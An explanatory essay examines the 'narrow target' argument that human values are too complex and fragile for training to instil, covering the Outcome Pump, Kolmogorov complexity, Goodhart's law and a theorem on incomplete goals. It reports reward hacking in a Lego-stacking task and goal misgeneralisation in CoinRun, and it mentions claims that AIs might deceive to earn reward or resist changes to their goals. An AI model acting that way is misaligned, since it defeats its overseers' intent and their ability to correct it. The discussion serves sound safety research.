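# The narrow target argument: whether human values are too hard to specify for AI, and what trained language models show

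## The argument and the terms it uses

The narrow target argument is that training a powerful AI will probably fail to give it goals that are good for people, because such goals are so hard to specify and so few among all the goals an AI could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended versions of it for about two decades. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated it for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

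The argument is older than the systems people now apply it to. Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, that as late as 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would craft AIs by hand. Today's best-known systems are language models, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing and can easily discuss human values. Much of the dispute is about whether that ability weakens the argument.

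### The steps

Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI could have any of a vast number of goals.
2. Only a few of those goals are good for people.
3. Picking out those few takes a great deal of information.
4. Strong optimisation, meaning a capable search for whatever best achieves a goal, turns a small error in the goal into a large loss.
5. Present training methods cannot aim an AI at a goal that precisely.
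6. So a powerful AI built with present methods will probably have a bad goal.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that makes people happy. The assistant it ends up with might pursue happiness, or it might pursue smiles on camera, cheerful messages or very long conversations. Those are a few of the goals in step 1, and most of the others have nothing to do with people. Even an assistant that pursued happiness could do so by putting a drug in the water supply. To exclude the drug, the company has to convey that people want their happiness to come from things like friends, work and good food, and that they want to choose for themselves. It also has to convey that the assistant shouldn't try to cheer up a widow at a funeral. According to step 3, the list of such corrections is very long.

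How much an omission matters depends on what the assistant can do. If it pursues smiles and has modest abilities, it will tell jokes. If it could reorganise an economy, it might find ways of producing smiles that nobody had thought to forbid, few of which would require anyone to be happy. Step 5 is the claim that training, which the company uses instead of writing the goal in directly, is too imprecise to give the assistant the right goal.

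These steps involve three questions that people often treat as one. Steps 2 and 3 are about whether anyone can specify human values. Step 5 is about whether training can make a system act on those values, which is a separate question because a system might describe kindness perfectly and still not act kindly. Step 4 is about how exact the match has to be.

### Goals as scores

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the usual method is to multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results:

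EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

Suppose a lonely woman writes to an assistant whose function counts smiles. Helping her join a choir has a 70% chance of leading to 40 smiles a week and a 30% chance of leading to 10, for an expected 31. Sending her jokes every day would lead to 35 a week for certain. So the assistant sends jokes, although she would much rather have the choir. Smiles are a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Value specification would mean producing an explicit, usable function that ranks outcomes as people would. In this case, it would rank the choir above the jokes.

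Developers don't write a table of utilities into a modern chatbot. Its "utility function" is a summary of the choices it makes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cautions that artificial agents may not be accurately described as having goals and optimising them.

An optimiser is a process or system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. A chess engine is one example. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "wanting" without making any claim about feelings. They say the chess engine Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. An optimiser is stronger when it can consider more options and predict their results better. The smile-counting assistant picks jokes when it has two options, but with a million it picks whichever yields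 the most smiles, which may be very far from anything the company had in mind.

### How training produces a model

Today's language models are neural networks. A network takes in text as numbers, combines them repeatedly with a fixed set of other numbers, called parameters or weights, and produces an answer. Changing the parameters changes the answer. Kraus writes that engineers arrange billions of parameters into repetitive mathematical structures, then refine them by running fairly simple algorithms over trillions of words for months. Nobody can look at 500 billion parameters and see what behaviour they encode.

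Gradient descent refines the network's parameters in repeated rounds. In each round, the training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and moves it a small step in that direction. Each round replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope and η sets the size of the step.

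A network with one parameter, θ, can illustrate gradient descent. If the error is (θ − 3)², it is zero when θ is 3. Starting at θ = 0, the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ up to 0.6. The next two steps move it to 1.08 and then 1.46, approaching 3. Training a real network adjusts billions of parameters at once, and many different settings may fit the training examples equally well. Which of these settings training finds depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some of them rather than others.

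During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its error is large when it gives the actual next word a low probability. Novels, advice columns and obituaries are full of information about what makes people happy or miserable, and a model that learns this information predicts the text better.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, ratings, written principles or tasks. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers often train another network, a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Raters might compare two replies to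 the lonely woman and choose the better one. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score new replies without the raters, but its score is also a proxy.

Even when everyone involved means well, training can fail because the reward is wrong. This is known as reward mis-specification. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when released, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

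In other cases the reward looks right throughout training, but the system still learns a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The essay *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun. The researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level during training. When they later placed the coin at random, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward could not steer gradient descent towards one rather than the other. The Lego and CoinRun systems were small and simple. They establish that such failures happen, but not how large the failures would be in a system trained on far more varied material.

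### The book's version

Yudkowsky and Soares write about artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* divides their explicit case into three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The narrow target argument supports the second premise. The review also identifies an unstated assumption behind this case, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals.

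Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be intricate, unforeseeable and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained." They illustrate how arbitrary values can be with a fable about intelligent birds that care about having a prime number of stones in their nests, much as most humans care about murder being wrong. Human morality and humour may be just as much accidents of our species' history. An AI with equally arbitrary concerns would have little reason to keep people around, because a world of flourishing people is not "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes."

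The book relies most on step 5. It describes AIs as "grown, not crafted", and its authors worry less that developers will write down a foolish goal than that developers cannot reliably instil any goal. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex, who then invented sucralose and contraception. They argue that no one watching from outside would have predicted those tastes. They are still confident about the outcome, and *IABIED Book Review* compares their reasoning to a lottery, where you can be sure that your ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win.

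The phrase "narrow target" appears in interviews about the book. The philosopher William MacAskill attributes it to Yudkowsky's appearance on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), and adds that the book contains a similar idea. The show notes for Rutt's *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* list "goodness as a narrow target" among the topics he and Soares discussed.

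Other researchers have argued for step 5 in more academic terms. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make the cautious case that AIs trained like today's most capable models *could* learn goals that people would find very undesirable, and could act deceptively to earn reward. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, go further. They argue that AIs able to automate large scientific projects *will* pursue unintended and catastrophic goals if developers build them with current methods. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI. The critic in the list below is Matthew Barnett.)

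### The reply from language models

The critics reply that a language model picks up human judgements during pretraining, along with everything else, and that a little post-training makes it act on them. Collier observes that the most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, and that this text encodes human values and ways of thinking.

Thorstad tests this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, on the grounds that the point of the task was to save lives and end suffering. The exchange is better evidence of what the model had learned about the request than of what a far more powerful system would do.

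The critics take issue with different steps:

- **Matthew Barnett**, step 3 (specification): language models can already judge outcomes much as people do.
- **Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose**, step 5 (training): gradient descent gives developers far more control over what a system learns than the argument allows.
- **William MacAskill**, the move from steps 1 and 2 to step 6 (counting): the number of bad goals tells you little about which goal training will produce.
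- **Katja Grace**, step 4 (the cost of small errors): an AI whose values differ slightly from human values need not cause a catastrophe.
- **Joe Carlsmith**, the precision that steps 4 and 5 demand (the exact match): an AI can be safe without having just the values people have.

Some of these critics still worry about AI. Carlsmith wrote what Thorstad calls a leading formulation of the argument that power-seeking AI could disempower humanity. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", and gives 1% to 40% as an example range.

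In 2007, Yudkowsky introduced the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that grants wishes literally, and in 2009 he published "Value is Fragile". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Grace published her objections in 2022, Matthew Barnett published his in 2023, and Pope and Belrose published theirs in 2023 and 2024. The book, the Hard Fork interview and MacAskill's review appeared in September 2025, and Carlsmith's essay on how human-like an AI's motivations need to be came out later that year.

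## How much information it takes to specify human values

Step 3 of the argument is that picking out the few good goals takes a lot of information. The usual illustration is a story about a rescue that goes wrong, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

### The Outcome Pump

The hero of the story, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and the hero's elderly mother is still inside. The hero owns an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome more likely by using a tiny time machine to reset time unless that outcome occurs. If you ask for heads and flip a coin, it comes up heads because time resets whenever it lands tails.

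The user can also set the device to favor more or less of something by giving each outcome its own probability of a reset. Outcomes with a lower reset probability become more likely. For a fair coin, if heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds of tails go from 1:1 to 99:1.

The Pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. So the user holds up a photo of the mother, has the software pick out the rest of her body, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air and away from the building, which makes a reset less likely under those settings.

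Using made-up numbers, suppose a rescue by firefighters starts out a thousand times more likely than an explosion. The rescue leaves the mother across the street, and one such history in a million escapes a reset. The explosion sends her much farther, and one in a hundred escapes. After the resets, the explosion is ten times more likely than the rescue.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, that history almost certainly resets. But a burning beam falls and crushes the user as they reach for the button, so they never press it and the history does not reset.

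Even if the wish forbids outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area, which is the obvious repair, the mother can still fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a longer wish in which each clause blocks a disaster that somebody has thought of. One clause rules out crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and another rules out waiting until the fire is out for someone to carry out her body.

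In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, a user asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. Specifying that she must be alive helps, but the user also cares whether she is badly burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether she ends up on a desert island away from everyone she knows. The user would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. It is less clear whether they would trade a convicted murderer's life, or every copy of a Bach fugue, for hers. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

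A human rescuer needs none of these clauses. It wouldn't occur to a firefighter to blow up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds like a complete request. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider the plans they would find appalling, so they don't notice that their wish doesn't rule them out.

The story supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky draws. Much of the trouble comes from rewarding distance without limit. If the user asked only for the mother to be outside and breathing in ten minutes, that would usually happen in whichever way was already most likely, which might well be a rescue by a firefighter. The user would be relying on what normally happens to fill in what the wish left out, which works less well for more unusual requests. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the story is about how much information a goal must contain, not whether an AI could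 understand the request.

### Bits and chance

The standard measure of information here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. It is measured in bits, each a 0 or a 1. A million repetitions of "01" have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

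For human values, the program would have to rank outcomes in a way that matched people's judgements. Yudkowsky grants that the program's length is finite, since a brain is finite, but says that this doesn't make it small. *Complexity of value*, a later encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, considers an AI that can't observe people after its developers finish it. The entry says that such an AI would need preferences containing a large amount of data to do right by people.

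If a specification has *k* bits and coin flips choose them, each flip has a one-half chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

P = (1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2^(−*k*)

The chance shrinks very fast as *k* grows, even for specifications that would look short on paper:

| Bits (*k*) | Length as plain text, at 8 bits a character | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about one character | 1 in 1,024 |
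| 100 | about 12 characters | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 13,333 | about 1,700 characters, or a page | about 1 in 10^4,013 |
| 1 billion | about 200 novels | about 1 in 10^301,000,000 |

The figure of 13,333 comes from Yudkowsky, who guessed in a 2024 comment under the story that human values might take "a few tens of thousands of bits" and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He gave no derivation. He said the number was hard to estimate, but that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose roughly the same problem.

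The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states an inference that the narrow target argument needs, that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to pursue human values because they have high Kolmogorov complexity. This would follow for an AI whose goal really was random. But the calculation, which gives a random string of *k* bits a 2^(−*k*) chance of being right, assumes that only one string is acceptable. If 2^*m* strings are acceptable, the chance rises to 2^(*m*−*k*). With *k* at 100 and 2^40 acceptable strings, it is about 1 in 10^18 instead of 1 in 10^30. A random choice would still almost certainly fail, but the correction could be much larger if people can live with many different versions of their values.

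If *k*, the number of bits needed to specify human values, is large, developers can't get the right goal by luck. But they don't choose goals at random, and the size of *k* doesn't determine how hard the right goal is to get on purpose. Yudkowsky himself allows that supplying the information might be as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A hundred people could do that in an afternoon, although each answer would have to settle something the earlier ones had left open.

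The value of *k* also depends on the language of the program. A program written for one computer will run on another if you put an interpreter in front of it, so for any object *x* and any two general-purpose languages A and B,

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity in each language and *c* is the length of the interpreter. The interpreter hardly matters when *x* takes trillions of bits to describe. If *x* takes 13,000 bits, the interpreter could easily be longer than the description. In a language with a built-in command for "what this person would approve of", *k* might be tiny, so a great deal depends on what an AI already knows when developers give it a goal.

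Nobody has measured *k* for human values in any programming language. A working program would give an upper bound, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. Arguments that *k* is large are therefore indirect.

### Reasons to expect a large number

The simplest reason is that people care about many different things. Yudkowsky cites the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

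One of these values can promote another without being only a means to it. Freedom, for instance, tends to make people happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom. But Yudkowsky points out that a powerful AI would have better ways to increase happiness, such as making a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. That plan wouldn't include freedom, and anyone who minds that must value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

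Yudkowsky explained where this variety came from in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early version of the comparison with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection could in principle have produced people who cared only about leaving copies of their genes, but brains that could reason about distant consequences evolved late. No earlier animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Natural selection instead produced a pleasure in eating fat, along with separate rewards for sex, building nests, helping siblings, making allies and finding things out.

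When brains became capable of long-range planning, people used it to get more of what they already liked. Evolution could not go back and replace all those rewards with a single goal. Yudkowsky writes that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire," and he calls the shards "godshatter." If this account is right, one sentence probably can't sum up what people want. But "a thousand" is a figure of speech, and a list of separate drives could still be fairly short. A thousand drives at 100 bits each would take 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

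Yudkowsky also argues mathematically that most strings cannot be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, but that is roughly the figure for saving ten bits. Fewer than 1 in 10^23 can be compressed by ten bytes, which is 80 bits.

The stronger figure doesn't help much, because the argument is about strings picked at random, whereas English prose and the motions of the planets compress well. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group, reports a related doubt from the philosopher Toby Ord. He thinks the belief that values are complex goes with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Many academic philosophers reject anti-realism, so he advises less confidence that values are complex.

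Participants in the reading group disagreed about Ord's point. One suggested that moral facts might turn out to be simple because so much of physics has. Another replied that physics is simple but history, geography and zoology are complicated, and morality could be like those. The reply seems right about human preferences, which are a product of history and zoology. Ord's doubt is stronger if the goal is to make an AI do what is morally right, regardless of what people want.

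### Smiling faces

Even a single item on Frankena's list may be hard to define. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

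In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario contradictory. He argued that a machine able to take over a galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that Yudkowsky must know this.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) is a reply to this. Suppose developers train a machine on pictures of three smiles, labelled positive, and of some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Later the machine encounters a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits all the training labels classifies it as a smile, and another rule that fits them equally well does not. Which rule the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

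The number of possible rules for recognising a smile is enormous. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels, so if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule labels every image "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled image eliminates at most half of the remaining rules. A learner that treated every rule as equally likely would have to see the labels of all 2^65,536 images before it could be sure of the right one.

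Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about an army that trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests but failed in the field, because the photos with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the photos without them on sunny ones. He says the story may not be true. In his other example, labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece had to make that moral judgement, so the labels could not convey it.

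Hibbard has turned out to be closer to right about recognition. The number of possible concepts was a poor guide to how many examples a network would need, because a network doesn't treat all concepts as equally likely. Current systems learn from examples to tell drawings of faces from faces. Yudkowsky also cited chess, where training a network on won and lost games hadn't worked. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by combining a search through possible moves with a network trained on games it had played against itself.

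Yudkowsky also objected that even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile, smiles would still be only a proxy, as they were for the smile-counting assistant. Once powerful, the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. A better smile detector wouldn't help, because the machine would already be labeling every smile correctly.

### Writing happiness in code

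In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that scores possible worlds higher the more happiness they contain. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only adds more terms to define. The programmer must eventually define every term using mathematical operations and the contents of a computer's memory.

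Bostrom calls the task of getting an AI to pursue human values the value-loading problem. The timing is awkward because an AI that isn't very intelligent may be unable to represent happiness, but a superintelligent one may resist any attempt to change its goals. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that programmers get "what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted."

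Bostrom's example is convincing evidence that happiness is hard to define by hand, but so is the appearance of a cat. Programmers failed for decades to write down what a cat looks like, and then neural networks learned it from photographs. Soon after Bostrom's book came out, the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly objected that Bostrom assumes researchers will solve computer vision, which is hard in the same way, yet treats the difficulty of writing down ethics as special. Davis thought that understanding human ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI would need it anyway to follow a story or manipulate people.

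Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that goals that look simple are also hard to specify. A company that tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible would still have to specify whether staples count, and whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long, snap at the first touch, or exist only in a simulated world. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the AI would need to leave some paper, and perhaps some people to use it.

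Petersen concludes that developers couldn't program any goal of real complexity in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals. This weakens one use of step 3. A large *k* makes human values unlikely to arise by chance, but a fully specified paperclip goal might have a large *k* too. Comparing the two goals requires knowing how much their *k* differs, and nobody has measured *k* for either.

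### The genome and shorter descriptions

The genome gives one rough upper limit on *k*. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, which makes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Whatever part of human values is innate has to fit in that space, along with the instructions for building the body. The true figure for values is presumably far smaller, and Yudkowsky's figure of tens of thousands of bits would fit easily. A network with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1,300 times as much space as the genome, so storing the innate part shouldn't be the obstacle.

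Using the genome's length as an upper limit on the information in human values leaves out the chemistry of the cell and the womb, which a genome needs to build a person. The limit also covers only what is innate. A medieval monk and a present-day banker could have very similar genes and still disagree about God, debt and honour. Culture accounts for much of that disagreement, and there is no equally simple limit on how much information culture adds.

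Yudkowsky concedes that a much shorter program could perhaps pick out human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories until it found a species like ours. It would need an enormous amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. He therefore limits his claim to methods that developers could acceptably use. That is sensible, but it means his claim is no longer purely about Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run.

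A more practical shortcut is to give the AI a rule for finding out what people value. Davis proposed, for example, that developers choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies the AI has read, and tell it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. He intended this only as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people.

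The instruction is 12 words long. The developers don't have to write down what is right and wrong, because that information is in the biographies and in whatever the AI has learned about people. One member of the reading group objected that if the rule referred to particular books, the AI could rewrite them. The same person suspected that much of the problem was in specifying what "disapproved" means. Davis acknowledged that the rule would be useless unless the AI already understood people very well.

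Yudkowsky's claim about complexity isn't an objection to such rules, because it is about an AI that gets no further information from people. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends having an AI learn and inherit human values in detail. So both he and Davis would have the AI get most of the information from people. They disagree about how hard it is to give the AI a rule that picks out people's values, rather than something that only resembled them in training, and makes the AI act on them. Knowing how long a full list of human values would be doesn't settle this disagreement.

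### Three meanings of "human values"

Matthew Barnett doubts that "human values" refers to a single thing that could be specified. He reconstructs the narrow target argument as four claims: there is something called human values, people broadly share it, an AI without it would be catastrophic, and it is an extremely narrow target. He thinks the term has at least three meanings, and that none of them makes all four claims true.

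"Human values" might mean what individuals want for themselves, such as money, status, and happiness for their own families. People don't share those goals, since each person mostly wants these things for someone different. The phrase might also mean the rules that let people live together, like those against murder and theft. These are shared, but Barnett doesn't think they are a narrow target, because many civilisations, perhaps even alien ones, could arrive at them independently. Or it might mean a culture's languages, tastes and customs. Those could be a narrow target, but cultures change all the time without catastrophe.

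The objection works against loose uses of the phrase "human values", but it is weaker against the Outcome Pump thought experiment, which requires only one person's judgements about one rescue. Those judgements may take a lot of information to write down even if nobody else shares them. An AI acting for everyone would also need a way to combine many people's judgements, and people disagree about how to do that too.

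Barnett's second meaning is the most likely to have a short specification. "Do not steal" takes three words, although a device like the Pump would also need to know what property and consent are. One person replied that an AI might follow much the same rules but not apply their protections to humans, just as people's rule against murder has never covered animals. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from human data and take over human jobs, so they will probably inherit human ideas about whom the rules protect. That is a prediction about training, and it could be wrong even if the rule is as short as he thinks.

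## Why a nearly correct goal could still lose most of what people value

Step 4 of the argument is that the result could still be terrible if developers gave an AI a goal containing almost everything people care about. This is value fragility, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when something optimises hard for them. It is separate from value complexity, because short and long goals alike could be either fragile or tolerant of small errors.

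### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but never got bored might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether that is possible.

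Some readers find this parochial, since a galaxy of alien minds might value things we can't imagine. Yudkowsky replies that he would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but that such a galaxy won't appear unless something that values variety and experience works to create it. He also doesn't expect most AIs to get bored, because an AI that maximises something would explore for a while, then repeat the best option it had found.

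Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, not that every omission would be. The essay contains less argument than its reputation suggests. He says that a full defence would rest on about three-quarters of his earlier posts, and that he is just delivering the conclusion.

People often explain fragility with a phone number. If you get one of the ten digits wrong, you don't reach someone who is 90% like your friend, because phone companies don't give similar people similar numbers. But if you get the last digit of a map coordinate wrong, you may still end up a few metres from the door. The comparison illustrates fragility, but it gives no reason to think that goals are like phone numbers rather than coordinates.

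### When a measure stops tracking the goal

A better reason comes from Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), this can happen in at least four ways, and the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure. The most relevant to fragility is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but heavy optimisation leads to extreme cases where it no longer does.

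Height is a reasonable proxy for skill at basketball, but a coach who picks players by height alone will end up with some who are tall and not much good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives this as an example of a milder problem, an imperfect correlation. Picking for extreme height would be worse, since the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.

Moral theories that agree on everyday cases may likewise diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. In Alexander's example, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, partly because they built their theories to fit the same everyday cases. But taken far enough, the utilitarian theory leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious one leads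 to everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Whether a "nearly correct" goal is dangerous depends on what "nearly" means. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V the value the AI's goal gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any possible outcome. If *o*\* is the best outcome and *ô* is the one the AI picks, then

U(*ô*) ≥ V(*ô*) − ε ≥ V(*o*\*) − ε ≥ U(*o*\*) − 2ε

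The middle step holds because the AI picked the outcome with the highest V. On a 100-point scale, maximising a goal that is never off by more than 2 points loses at most 4 points, however powerful the AI is. So a goal that is nearly right everywhere is safe to maximise. A goal is dangerous if it is nearly right in every case anybody has checked but badly wrong about some other outcome, because a strong optimiser may find that outcome if its V is high.

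Whether errors in a measure ruin the result can depend on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and have normal distributions of the same width centred on zero, on average half of any score is real value, so a plan that scores 20 is still better on average than one that scores 10. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from enormous errors, and among the highest-scoring plans a higher score goes with a lower real value.

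Carlsmith's version of the fragility argument assumes something like the thick-tailed case. He suggests that in a large enough space of possibilities, the correlation between the true utility function and a slightly wrong one breaks down. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith says this isn't airtight, because somebody would need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states more flatly that gaps between a developer's intent and a model's behaviour can lead to significant failures under strong optimisation. It is well established that such failures can happen, but much less clear how often they would.

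### A theorem about goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of fragility for incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

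If this process settles down, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled yet.

That might not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to guarantee disaster. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.) This holds, for example, when value and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's cost keeps rising at some minimum rate, and the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The second is that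 at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you name, whichever optimisation algorithm it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Since well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. They found the same pattern whichever two attributes the proxy included.

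The loss in this example is moderate, though. If the proxy counts revenue and engagement equally and no attribute can go below zero, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing else, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. The theorem's unlimited losses require something that can keep getting worse.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalising the link between Goodhart's law and an AI's effect on humanity, but adds that neither they nor other researchers on Goodhart's law were directly concerned with which models would be informative about extinction. That seems a fair limit on the theorem, which shows that leaving something out of an AI's goal can cause unbounded loss under stated conditions, but not that the real world meets those conditions.

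### Three goods and a budget of 9

The harm from leaving a good out of an AI's goal depends on whether people can make up for the missing good with more of the others. Suppose an AI has to split a budget of 9 among three goods, *x*, *y* and *z*, that people value equally, but its goal leaves out *z*. It chooses (4.5, 4.5, 0), while the best split is (3, 3, 3).

Suppose the three goods *x*, *y* and *z* are schools, clinics and parks. If value is the sum of the square roots, √*x* + √*y* + √*z*, the best plan is worth 3√3, or about 5.20. The AI's plan is worth 2√4.5, or about 4.24, which is 82% of the maximum. People lose parks entirely, but the extra schools and clinics make up for much of that loss.

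If value is instead the cube root of the product, (*xyz*)^(1/3), the best plan is worth 3 and the AI's plan is worth nothing. No amount of *x* or *y* makes up for having no *z*, much as no amount of food or water makes up for having no air.

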